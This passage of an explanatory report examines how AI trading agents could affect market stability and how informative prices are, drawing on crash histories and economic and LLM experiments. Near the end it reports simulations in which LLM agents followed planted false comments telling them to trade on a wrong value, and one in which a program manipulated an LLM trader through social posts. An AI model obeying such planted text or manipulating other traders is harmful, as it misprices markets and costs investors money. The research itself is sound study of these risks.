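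Fast traders can do harm even when their trading pattern doesn't change. On a calm day, somebody else soon buys what they sell, but on May 6 they sold into a market that was running out of buyers.

### The dispute over the cause

CFTC and SEC staff treat the mutual fund group's selling program as the trigger. In 20 minutes, it produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. In an earlier, similar program, the group took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time. However, the 35,000 contracts that the 20-minute program sold before the pause were less than half of investors' net sales in that period.

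Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers to sell and waited for others to accept them, which would make it a patient seller. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

Others blame the fast traders. In a June 2010 survey cited in slides on the Kirilenko research, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. The serious version of this argument is that fast traders compete with slower ones for immediacy, the ability to trade at once. On the days before the crash, the 16 accounts made 34% of all purchases that accepted a standing offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the best offer rose. By taking the last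 contracts at the old price, they left slower traders with a worse one. The 2,000 contracts they sold on May 6 were few compared with 80,000, but nearly twice the number that buyers were still offering to take at the bottom.

In the fast traders' defense, they had bought those contracts from earlier sellers. They also traded much the same way on days without a crash, so their behavior alone can't explain why the market broke down on May 6, though it could have made the breakdown worse.

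A third explanation is fragmentation, the division of trading among many venues. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken, which would have separated sellers in one market from buyers in the other. In CME Group's account, shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the E-mini had begun to rise. The New York Stock Exchange had interrupted normal trading in them, and orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. CME runs the market where the crash began, so it has an interest in blaming other markets. Fragmentation explains well why some shares fell to a cent when the E-mini, which trades in one place, lost only 5%. It explains less convincingly why the E-mini fell first.

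These explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different stages of the crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence better than any single explanation does.

### August 2007: the same shares in many funds

Three years earlier, some of the most successful hedge funds had lost large sums while the wider stock market looked calm. The funds used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. The shares they bought and the shares they shorted were equal in value, so a rise or fall in the whole market was supposed to have little effect.

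Outsiders couldn't see the funds' positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Every day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. In 2006 its daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52%.

| Date in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
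|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that the owners of one or more large portfolios of this type had to sell quickly, perhaps because they had lost money on mortgage-related debt and needed cash. Suppose two funds each have $25 million of capital, own $100 million of share A and are short $100 million of share B. The first fund closes its positions, which pushes A down 3% and B up 3%. The second fund loses $3 million on each position, a total of 24% of its capital, even though there is no news about either company and an index with equal amounts of A and B doesn't move.

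The second fund's positions were eight times its capital before the loss and are now more than ten times. To restore the old ratio, it must close positions worth about $48 million, which pushes both prices further the way they were already moving and hurts the next fund. With this much borrowing, the simulated strategy would have lost about 27% of its capital in three days and regained most of that on Friday, but many real funds had already cut their positions by then.

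The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying each other. Khandani and Lo point out that the funds searched the same historical data, found the same patterns, and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. In their account, the funds whose holdings overlapped most with the portfolio that started the selling lost the most.

The losses built up over days, which gave managers time to decide to sell, so fast trading was not the cause. Overlapping holdings and debt together caused the damage, since a fund that owed nothing could have waited until Friday. In August 1998, when a Russian default forced bond funds to sell, the same simulated strategy was barely affected. Khandani and Lo think that such strategies had less money and less borrowing behind them then, and that fewer firms combined them with bond trading.

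Intermediaries seem to have withdrawn in 2007, as they did in 2010. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used data on individual trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy. The strategy lost money in the week of August 6 but made money before and after. They infer that market makers put less capital at risk from August 8, and that funds had begun selling similar portfolios in July. Both papers rely on simulations, and Khandani and Lo stress that the evidence is indirect. In 2007 they wrote that some insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those insiders might not have seen the whole picture.

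The funds' shared positions were not obviously mistakes, because the simulated strategy recovered so quickly. Measuring how often the funds were wrong together would therefore not have revealed the danger. For people who let AI agents pick shares, 2007 is a closer parallel than 2010. Zhang's three models nearly always output Buy, and a person who runs one agent can't see how many others own the same shares. If the owners have borrowed to buy them, one large sale could force others to sell, even if every agent trades only once a day.

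### October 15, 2014: no large order

Prices can swing suddenly without a large buyer or seller. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points in six minutes and rose almost all the way back in the next six. Yields fall when prices rise, so prices briefly rose about 1.4%. The U.S. Treasury and four other agencies examined individual firms' trades and found no single cause and no large order that set off the swing (joint report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, 2015). According to Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues' summary of the findings, each type of firm's net holdings changed only modestly during those 12 minutes, although trading volume was 6 to 10 times its average.

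The episode also shows that a narrow gap between buying and selling prices can be misleading. High-speed trading firms kept their gaps narrow but offered much smaller quantities. Banks widened theirs, and for a time they offered few or no bonds for sale on the main trading platforms. Someone who looked only at the fast firms' prices would have thought the market was healthy, although a fairly small order could have moved the price. In a prediction market too, the amount on offer near the current price is a better sign of robustness than the gap.

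Trading continued throughout, and the platforms for the bonds themselves had no automatic pause. The price still came back within minutes, so prices can recover without a pause.

No official body appears to have attributed a crash in 2025 or 2026 to AI trading. This is weak evidence that AI agents are safe, because investigators took nearly five months to publish findings on the 2010 crash and nine months to publish findings on the 2014 event. To attribute a crash to AI trading, they would also need records showing which orders came from language models.

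### When a brief error matters

Someone who wants to know what a share is worth can usually ignore a ten-minute error. If a price is 5% too low for ten minutes of a 390-minute trading day, its average over the day is only 0.13% too low. The error has a larger effect on an average weighted by trading volume if trading is heavier in those ten minutes than in the rest of the day. If it is ten times as heavy, those minutes account for 21% of the day's volume, and the average is 1% too low.

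People who trade while prices are wrong do much worse. Many of the extreme trades on May 6 came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left stop orders with their brokers. The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, so sales at half the earlier price were not cancelled.

Recovery on May 6 also depended on conditions that a small prediction market may lack. Traders could compare the E-mini with the shares in the index, they had plenty of money, and they knew the market would still be open the next day. An LMSR market maker has no inventory limit and never withdraws, but a mistaken price stays where it is until somebody trades against it. With b = 100, an AI agent that misreads a headline can push the price from 0.70 to 0.30 for about $85. A trader who knew that 0.70 was right could expect to earn about $34 by moving the price back, which may be too little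 to attract anyone.

A one-off vote has no later trades to correct its errors. If nine AI judges consult a web page during the ten minutes it contains an error, their verdict stays wrong after the page's owner corrects it, unless somebody repeats the vote.

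## The incentive to find new information

Traders can correct a wrong price only if some of them know it is wrong, and finding that out usually costs money. Even if a market recovers from every crash within minutes, its prices will not reflect facts that nobody had a reason to look for.

### Why some mispricing has to remain

Suppose a share trades at $10 and is equally likely to be worth $9 or $11. Research that costs $10,000 reveals which. An investor who learns that the share is worth $11 buys 15,000 of them. The buying pushes the price up, so the investor pays $10.20 on average. That is a gain of 80 cents a share, or $12,000, which leaves $2,000 after paying for the research. If the price jumped to $11 as soon as anybody knew the answer, the investor would gain nothing on the shares and lose the $10,000 spent on research. Nobody would do the research, and the price would stay at $10.

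Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built a model of this problem. Traders either pay a cost c to learn part of an asset's future payoff or just watch the price. The amount of the asset on sale varies at random, so those who only watch can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a small supply. The more traders pay, the more the price reveals, and the less another trader gains by paying. The market settles where both groups do equally well, which in their main example means

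variance of the payoff given the price = e^(2ac) × variance of the payoff given the research,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the price leaves 22% more variance than the research does. That gap is what rewards research, and Grossman and Stiglitz call it an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Without the random supply, the model has no equilibrium at all. If others pay, the price reveals everything and paying is a waste, but if nobody pays, it is worth starting.

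Random trading doesn't make the price less informative in this model as long as some traders are still uninformed. It hides what informed traders are doing, which makes research more profitable and attracts more of them. A crowd of AI agents trading for no good reason might therefore do little lasting harm. Cheaper information makes the price more informative. Halving the cost shrinks the gap from 22% to 11%. AI should improve prices if it makes every kind of information cheaper and leaves the reward for research unchanged, but there is reason to doubt both conditions.

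### How fast algorithms can cut the reward

An algorithm that recognises the pieces of a large investor's order can buy first and sell to the investor at a higher price. If this raises the average purchase price in the example from $10.20 to $10.50, the investor earns only $7,500 from research that cost $10,000. The investor skips the research next time, so the algorithm has no informed order to detect.

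Stiglitz raised this concern in 2014. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021) reviews the models that followed. In Yang and Zhu's model, an informed trader who fears detection adds random trades as a disguise and also does less research. In Baldauf and Mollner's, faster algorithms reduce research and narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, so a market can become cheaper to trade in while its prices reveal less. There is some evidence that informed traders can be detected, since studies of Swedish and Canadian shares found that high-frequency traders can apparently identify large institutional orders.

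### Prices before earnings reports

Outsiders can't observe how much research investors do, but they can see how much of a company's news is already in its share price before the company publishes its earnings. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured this with the price jump ratio, which is the return from one trading day before the earnings report to two days after it, divided by the return over the whole month up to and including those days.

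Suppose a share gains 10% over that month, with 4 percentage points of the gain coming in the announcement period. The ratio is then 0.4, and 60% of the news was in the price beforehand. A ratio of 0.9 would mean that only 10% was.

Weller studied 54,879 stock-quarters of American data and found that prices contained 9% to 13% less information before announcements for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. In the example with a ratio of 0.4, a fall of that size would reduce the share of news already in the price from 60% to between 52% and 55%.

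Algorithms might simply trade more in shares that few people research. To address this, Weller used differences in algorithmic trading that come from a share's earlier price. The smallest allowed price step, or tick, is one cent, which is 0.1% of a $10 share but 0.01% of a $100 share. Algorithms trade more when the tick is small relative to the price. The method works only if no other difference between expensive and cheap shares affects how early their news gets out.

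A government experiment avoids that assumption. From October 2016 to October 2018, the SEC raised the tick, the minimum price increment, from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen stocks of smaller companies and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. A larger tick makes it more expensive for an algorithm to step in front of another trader's order. Lee and Watts (2018) found in *Tick Size Tolls* that algorithmic trading fell by about 11% in the stocks with the larger tick.

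They also found four signs of more research before earnings reports. Returns in the preceding weeks predicted the earnings surprise better, less of the total price change came at the announcement (a lower "jump ratio"), and share prices moved less in step with the whole market. More people looked up the companies' filings on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Once the reports were out, prices adjusted to the news no more slowly.

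The random assignment shows what a larger tick does, but it can't isolate the effect of algorithmic trading, because the larger tick also widened the gap between buying and selling prices and cut trading volume by about 18%. Either change could have affected who did research. EDGAR traffic is also a limited sign of discovery, because the filings are already public, and reading them more closely improves the analysis of known facts without adding new ones.

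Both studies concern news that the company was about to publish anyway. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) repeats the economist Jack Hirshleifer's point that trading early on such news earns a private profit but has little value for society. If algorithms only made the news reach prices a few weeks later, most people who use prices would lose little.

### Longer horizons, and a Canadian counterexample

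Gider and colleagues used a longer horizon, measuring how well share prices predict differences in companies' cash flows and investment one to five years later. High-frequency trading reached 13 of the 18 stock markets they studied at different times, from early 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India. Taxes, fees or trading rules kept it out of the other five, all in Asia.

After high-frequency trading arrived, prices became worse at predicting cash flows two or more years ahead. The measure of how well they predicted cash flows fell by at least half a standard deviation at those horizons, and by 71% of a standard deviation at five years. Mutual funds' holdings also moved closer to the market as a whole, which is consistent with fund managers researching individual companies less.

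The losses are large, and no report would have revealed the missing information within weeks. But high-frequency trading was not assigned to markets at random, and Gider and colleagues had to infer its start from jumps in cancelled orders and falls in trade size. They concluded that neither the financial crisis nor the growth of index-tracking funds explained the result. With only 18 markets, something else that changed at about the same time could still explain it.

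*Trading on Long-Term Information* (Garriott and Riordan, 2020), a Bank of Canada staff paper, reports evidence to the contrary. Garriott and Riordan used records of individual trading accounts on the Toronto Stock Exchange from 2005 to 2015. They labeled accounts as informed if they repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before earnings surprises. These accounts' profits grew steadily to three billion Canadian dollars over the 11 years, and their trading volume showed no trend after the financial crisis. The jump ratio didn't change over the period, and it was no higher in shares with more short-term trading, even with Weller's method.

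The informed investors seem to have been good at hiding what they knew. They spread their trades over weeks, mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, and traded most when uninformed trading was volatile. Short-term traders, whose orders predicted the next five seconds' price change, tended to sell to the informed investors before good news and buy from them before bad news, instead of racing ahead of them.

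This is the only one of the four studies that observes informed investors directly, but it selects them by their success. That selection partly explains their profits before surprises, but not why those profits were steady. The sample also has 307 shares and at most about 13,500 stock-quarters, a quarter as many as Weller's, so the study could miss a modest effect.

The Canadian results also show that plenty of research doesn't guarantee informative prices. About 80% of the price response to earnings surprises came in the week of the report and the week after, although informed accounts had been buying or selling for weeks. Garriott and Riordan suggest that informed investors' skill at hiding their trades, rather than a drop in research, could explain the findings of Weller and of Lee and Watts. The evidence leans towards less information reaching prices early, but the cause is still in dispute.

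### Why better analysis weakens private clues

All four studies are about speed, but language models are more likely to change how well traders analyse public information. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) examines how that affects prices by comparing two investors. One visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders. The other uses AI to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that wasn't already in the public record.

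In his model, every investor has a noisy private clue about the economic condition that drives an asset's payoff. The number of extra shares an investor buys when the clue improves by one unit is

β/(γv),

where β is how far the clue moves the investor's forecast, v is the variance that remains in the forecast and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Better analysis of public data lowers β, because the clue has less left to explain. It also lowers v, which encourages larger positions. Shimao's numerical example shows which effect is stronger.

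| | Weak public analysis | Strong public analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the condition before the clue (variance) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the clue, β | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Remaining variance of the payoff, v | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Extra shares bought per unit of clue | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The weight falls by 60%, but the risk falls by only 20% because part of the payoff is luck that no analysis can predict. So investors trade half as much on the same clue. If all of them upgraded, the clues' effect on total orders would halve while random trading stayed the same, and the precision of the price as a signal of private knowledge would fall to a quarter of its earlier level.

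Shimao proved that this precision can't rise in the first round of trading after an upgrade, and that it falls if the upgrade improves forecasts. The proof assumes each investor uses one fixed weight for the clue and one fixed estimate of risk. He also gives a counterexample in which investors adjust both to the day's public news. Their forecasts improve, but average precision rises by 42%.

The clue must also concern what AI is getting better at predicting. Suppose AI instead removes an unrelated risk, such as uncertainty about interest rates, and v falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while β stays at 0.5. Investors who are equally averse to risk would then trade a third more on their clues. A fact that can't be predicted from the public record, such as a factory fire, should keep its influence on the price.

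Shimao holds the quality of the clues fixed, so investors in his model trade less on what they know but never stop gathering information. His formula for the value of extra computing also gives the value of a clue, which connects the model to Grossman and Stiglitz. With the numbers in the table, the clue is worth 0.144 units of money to an investor with weak public analysis and 0.020 to one with strong analysis, a drop of 86%. If research costs an amount between those two values, investors who upgrade to strong analysis will stop paying for it. The value is unlikely to fall by the full 86%, because the price would reveal less as investors stopped doing research, and clues would regain some of their value.

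### New facts and shared analysis

The same trades can make a price more useful to people with weaker tools. Shimao splits the information such a reader gets from a price into two parts. The first is new facts, meaning what someone could still learn from the price after doing the best available analysis of the public record. The second is shared analysis, meaning conclusions from public data that the reader couldn't have reached alone but can infer from the price. The two parts always add up to the total, though the second can be negative.

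He calculated both parts in a simulated market where 55% of investors could upgrade. The upgrade let them use three earlier rounds of prices, payouts and economic indicators instead of only the latest indicators. The table gives the amounts in nats, a unit of information.

| What the price tells a reader with weak tools | Nobody upgraded | All 55% upgraded, everyone retrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
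| New facts | 0.18 | 0.15 | −13% |
| Shared analysis | 0.18 | 0.33 | +84% |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.48 | +36% |

Much of the loss of private information came from investors who never upgraded. They retrained their old forecasting methods on the new prices, learned more from those prices, and put less weight on their own private information. In a simpler economy, Shimao proved that the amount of new information falls and the total rises when a small share of investors upgrades. For larger shares, he relied on calculation. He found a stable outcome in 147 of 180 versions of the simulated market, and both effects appeared in all 147.

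He also ran markets in which small neural networks learned to forecast and trade. Seeing the price improved an outside observer's dividend forecasts. When the 55% switched from a small network to a larger one, that improvement grew by 12.4% for an observer with the small network and shrank by 6.8% for an observer with the large one. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44%, because the price already reflected much of the extra analysis. He did only three training runs for each level of adoption. The networks' trading rules were also still changing after twelve rounds of retraining on fresh data, so these results describe markets partway through learning.

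### Tests with real earnings and language models

Shimao's evidence from outside the simulations is weaker. He used two statistical models to predict the gap between companies' earnings and analysts' forecasts, across 58,807 firm-quarters from 2018 to 2025. The simple model used a few accounting figures and past returns, while the richer one used longer histories and could find complex patterns. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

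This fits the idea that people who can't do the analysis themselves can benefit from others' analysis through prices. But both gains are tiny, and the data don't show which investors used AI or what private information they had, so the test can't show whether AI trading has reduced the amount of new information in prices.

In the other test, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the anonymous accounts of 50 companies, along with an invented estimate, attributed to a research group, of the next earnings surprise. Shimao changed the estimate from bad to good and measured how far each model's forecast moved. When the prompt also included past share returns, GPT-5.2 moved its forecast by 0.75 for each unit of change in the estimate and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.71, about 6% less. Without the past returns, the difference was about 3%.

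The newer model may need the estimate less because it extracts more from the public data, but other results count against this explanation. Both models relied more on the estimate when they had the return history. The history also didn't improve a statistical forecast of these companies' earnings. In an earlier trial with 20 companies, most of the difference between the models remained when Shimao swapped in another company's returns. The newer model also reacted more strongly when he made the estimate less reliable, so it may just treat uncertain evidence differently.

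The models did follow the theory when the value of the public data was clear. In an artificial problem, the correct weight on the private estimate fell from 0.67 with no useful public observations to 0.24 with twelve, and both models used almost exactly the correct weights. Language models can thus make the substitution that Shimao describes, but nobody has shown that their use in real markets has reduced the private information in prices.

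### Who gains and who loses

In the simulated market, the variance in a reader's estimate of the economic condition falls by 22% for the reader with weak tools and rises by 5% for the reader with the best tools. A price can therefore become more accurate for most readers while containing fewer new facts. A Brier score could reflect the gain in accuracy but not the loss of new facts.

The balance depends on how many readers have weak tools. If anyone can ask an AI system to analyse the public record, fewer people need the price for that analysis, and more people lose out, as the well-equipped reader does.

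Company managers are in a similar position. They already know their own accounts, so a share price helps them only if it contains something they don't know, such as what outsiders have learned about a competitor or a new market. In a doctoral dissertation, Yan (2019) found that when algorithmic trading was heavier, companies' investment responded less to their share prices and their later performance was worse. These results are consistent with managers having less to learn from prices, but companies with heavy algorithmic trading may differ in other ways.

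### Whether AI agents could find the facts themselves

AI agents could also do the supplier visit, or something close to it, by phoning shops to ask what is selling or counting cars in satellite pictures of factory car parks. If this makes new facts much cheaper to collect, Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts more informative prices, and the loss Shimao describes could reverse.

There seems to be no direct evidence yet that AI agents have found new information. Galanis writes that they can gather private information, but he gave the agents in his markets their facts, so his experiment doesn't test this. Vaticinus Research found a slight edge for forecasters with research tools, but those tools mostly search published material, so even a clear gain would probably have come from better reading of that material.

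Falling profits from reading the news could push investors to look for new facts. *The Market Is the Reward* cites a 2026 study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 predicted share returns from company news, but less well as more investors adopted language models. Once everyone reads the news equally well, an investor can gain an advantage only by knowing something that others don't.

But an agent's search is easy to copy. Suppose a fact is worth $10,000 in trading profits and an agent can find it for $100. If all who find it have an equal chance of trading first, sending another agent is profitable until 100 are looking. Together they spend the whole $10,000 on a fact that one could have found for $100, and the price is no more informative than if only one had looked. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2025) reaches a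 related conclusion with a different model, in which, as information gets cheaper, traders spend too much on acquiring it and trade too heavily on it.

The opposite problem arises when a fact is expensive to find but easy to infer from the finder's trades. An investor who spends $10,000 on a factory visit still needs to earn it back before other agents notice the orders. Cheaper agents lower the cost of some research, but they also make it cheaper to spot trades based on someone else's research.

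## AI traders reading the same news

A trader that spots an informed investor's orders can profit by copying them. But when many traders copy each other, their orders stop adding information to the price, even if each trader knows something useful.

### How two early trades can mislead a crowd

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $0 or $100, and anyone can buy or sell it at a fixed price of $50. Traders act one at a time. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did but not their signals. A trader who finds both values equally likely follows their own signal.

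The first two traders have good signals and buy. The third has a bad signal but can infer two good ones from their purchases. The bad signal cancels one of them, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth $100, so the third trader buys too. The third trader would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that purchase and is in the same position as the third. From then on everyone buys, whatever their signals, which economists call an informational cascade.

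Each trader in a cascade acts sensibly, but adding more traders no longer makes the market more accurate. A cascade starts once the numbers of purchases and sales differ by two. If each trader's own information is right 70% of the time, the cascade goes the right way with probability 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. A million traders are then about as accurate as a majority vote of five people who decide independently.

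*Critical Market Crashes* lists two conditions for a cascade: people act in sequence, seeing earlier actions but not the information behind them, and they have only a few actions to choose from. A moving price can prevent a cascade. If a market maker raises the price after each purchase to the value that the purchase implies, the price reaches about $84 after two purchases. The third trader, who thinks the share is worth $70, then sells, which reveals the bad signal. Following the crowd is profitable again only if the price moves too slowly, for example because the market maker believes most orders are random.

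### Language models herded less than professionals

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models the same test that 32 finance professionals in London had taken for a 2009 study. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Before each trade, participants stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, which shows directly whether the signal affected their decision.

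| Decision | Professionals, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | Professionals, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Trade on one signal, sit out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Follow the majority whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

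The remaining decisions were mostly refusals to trade. The professionals' figures in the last two rows are estimates, because the original study didn't report them in this form.

The models avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly. With a slowly adjusting price, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never herded. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, and sold. It had ignored the earlier trades, which implied a value of 83. Some of the agents in Galanis's markets seem to have failed in the same way.

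In this market the failure helps keep the price accurate, because every order still reveals a signal and the market maker combines these signals. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) simulated 100 rounds of trading. Traders who always followed their own signals brought the price to the true value. Traders who herded whenever that was profitable usually brought it there faster, but sometimes the price got stuck at a wrong value.

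Owners who tune their agents for profit could bring herding back. When Hansen and Lee told the models in which cases herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

The models were also less logical than the table suggests. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, a quarter of all decisions were outright errors, such as selling on good news. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong with these colors, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

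These models are old, and a laboratory game is a poor guide to live trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, found no study measuring herding among agents in real markets. It also describes an experiment in which language models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. Agents may therefore ignore other traders and still follow a text they have all read.

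Hansen and Lee's design gives each agent its own signal, so it rules out agents acting alike because they share the same information. Agents who all follow one newswire act alike without copying each other, which *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) calls unintentional herding. For language models, this looks like a larger risk than copying.

### True and false news in a simulated market

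Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divided each agent's order into a part that corrects the price and a remainder:

order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder,

where λ measures how strongly the agent responds to mispricing. Suppose λ is 1.5 and a share worth $120 trades at $100. The corrective part is then a purchase of 30 shares. An agent that buys 34 has a remainder of 4, perhaps because the price has been rising. Correlated remainders keep pushing the price however large the crowd is, like shared errors in an average.

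Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the mispricing, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the mispricing explained, and calculated how strongly the remainders were correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

The remainders were more similar in pairs of more capable models, on both measures of general ability. Sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Averaging any number of such models leaves an estimated variance of at least 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so even a large group reduces variance only about as much as two independent models would.

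The trend with capability fits the leaderboard studies, but the reported significance (p = 0.001 or lower) overstates the evidence for it because the test treats the 21 pairs of models as independent. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift much of the result. The remaining correlation also may not reflect a shared mistake, since good traders should all respond to analysts' opinions if those opinions are informative.

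Ross and colleagues then put the agents in a market for one share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Every agent saw a noisy estimate of that value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. The agents in each simulated market were copies of a single model.

The price stayed closer to the true value as AI agents replaced more of the random traders. With only AI traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously and so corrected the price least. Agents that think alike therefore do no harm when the information they all read is true. The test was easy, though, because the software gave the agents an estimate of the true value and they only had to act on it.

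In the next version, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were a mix of vague good and bad news, every order still pushed the price towards the true value. Ross and colleagues then replaced them with comments that all claimed the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The error then grew with the number of AI traders, and when all traders were AI agents, it reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price the right way fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

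This is the clearest demonstration so far that a shared source can make AI traders harm a market they would otherwise help, but the size of the effect means little outside the simulation. The comments reported false news and also told agents to trade on the lower value, so an agent that obeyed would aim for a price of about $77 to $80 when the share was worth $100. Part of the error therefore comes from agents following instructions. Each condition was run only three times. Random traders are also an odd comparison, because they don't read anything and can't be misled. People who read eight unanimous comments every round might have done just as badly. Nobody in the market both knew the correct value and had the money to bet on it.

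The experiments also don't establish the claim in the paper's title. The false comments caused the damage, and no test raised the models' capability while holding everything else fixed. Sonnet sent the most orders in the wrong direction, but three models are too few to show a trend. The result suggests that adding other developers' models would be a weak defense, since models from both Anthropic and Google followed the comments.

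Someone could plant such comments on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader who relied on the sentiment of the posts, and raised its profit by about 50%.

### The text of an announcement decides which models trade

Mixing models also helps less than it seems to if only some of them respond to a given piece of news. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with 15 agents, five each on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In 30 matched pairs of runs, a company announced it was cutting a fifth of its staff. One version of the announcement gave only the facts, and the other also explained them.

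| Model family | Agents who traded, factual text | Agents who traded, explanatory text | Share of orders, factual text | Share of orders, explanatory text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14% | 75% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 48% | 40% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama | 18% | 15% | 22.5% | 11.8% |

Each family supplied a third of the agents throughout. Every Mistral order was a purchase and most of the others were sales, so the market as a whole switched from net selling to net buying. With the factual text, sales outnumbered purchases by 54 over the 30 runs, and with the explanatory text, purchases outnumbered sales by 55.

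A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared order shares, would not have shown this change. It was 0.44 with both texts because one dominant model family had replaced another. Net order flow can also fail to show such a change. In a second event, where a company issued new shares, changing the text raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points and cut Llama's by 61, while net orders barely moved.

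Besides being worded differently, the explanatory layoff text added consequences of the layoffs and described how some traders were reacting, which an agent could reasonably treat as news. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore ran a larger experiment, with a plan registered in advance, on six new events, including a customer contract, a patent licence and the sale of a division. Both versions of each announcement contained the same facts, but one version added two sentences that called one fact favorable and another unfavorable.

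The experiment used 1,500 matched pairs for each event and was then repeated with independently worded texts. In both rounds, the mix of models behind the orders changed far more than chance could explain. On average, the two added sentences shifted 21% of orders from one model family to another in the first round and 14% in the second. But the same families gained and lost under both wordings in only three of the six events.

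The effect on buying was more consistent. Purchases per market fell from 4.6 to 1.3 in the first round and from 3.5 to 1.5 in the second, while sales rose slightly. Adding one favorable and one unfavorable remark, with no new facts, removed nearly all of the net buying. The remarks also made the text longer, so length rather than opinion could explain some or all of the change.

Companies, journalists and data vendors, not investors, choose how to describe an event. A broker whose customers use five different models could therefore get orders mainly from users of one model after one press release and mainly from users of another after the next, depending on the wording.

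None of this shows that prices became less accurate, because the shares had no true value to compare prices with. Suppose one model values a share correctly and another values it $2 too high. If both trade equally, the price might be $1 too high. If only the first trades, the error disappears, and if only the second trades, it grows to $2. Selective trading can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the models that respond to a text are the ones that interpret it correctly. The three models are also small and old, and stronger ones might respond less to a stray opinion.

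### Bubbles and stalled markets

Agents can also move a price together without any news, by reacting to the price itself. Results so far differ widely. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning and colleagues had language models trade an asset whose expected dividends the models knew. According to Hansen and Lee, the models kept prices near the value implied by those dividends. Human traders in comparable experiments often create bubbles.

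Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found both outcomes when they tested 15 models. Their market has six agents who forecast the next price for 50 rounds, and the forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is also the asset's true value, 3/0.05.

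But wrong forecasts nearly come true as well. If all six agents keep forecasting 80, the price is 79. Agents earn up to 1,300 points a round for accuracy and nothing if they miss by more than 7, so each gets about 1,276 points for a forecast a third above the true value of 60. If one agent switches to 60, the price falls only to 76, so that agent misses by 16 and earns nothing, while the others still earn about 850.

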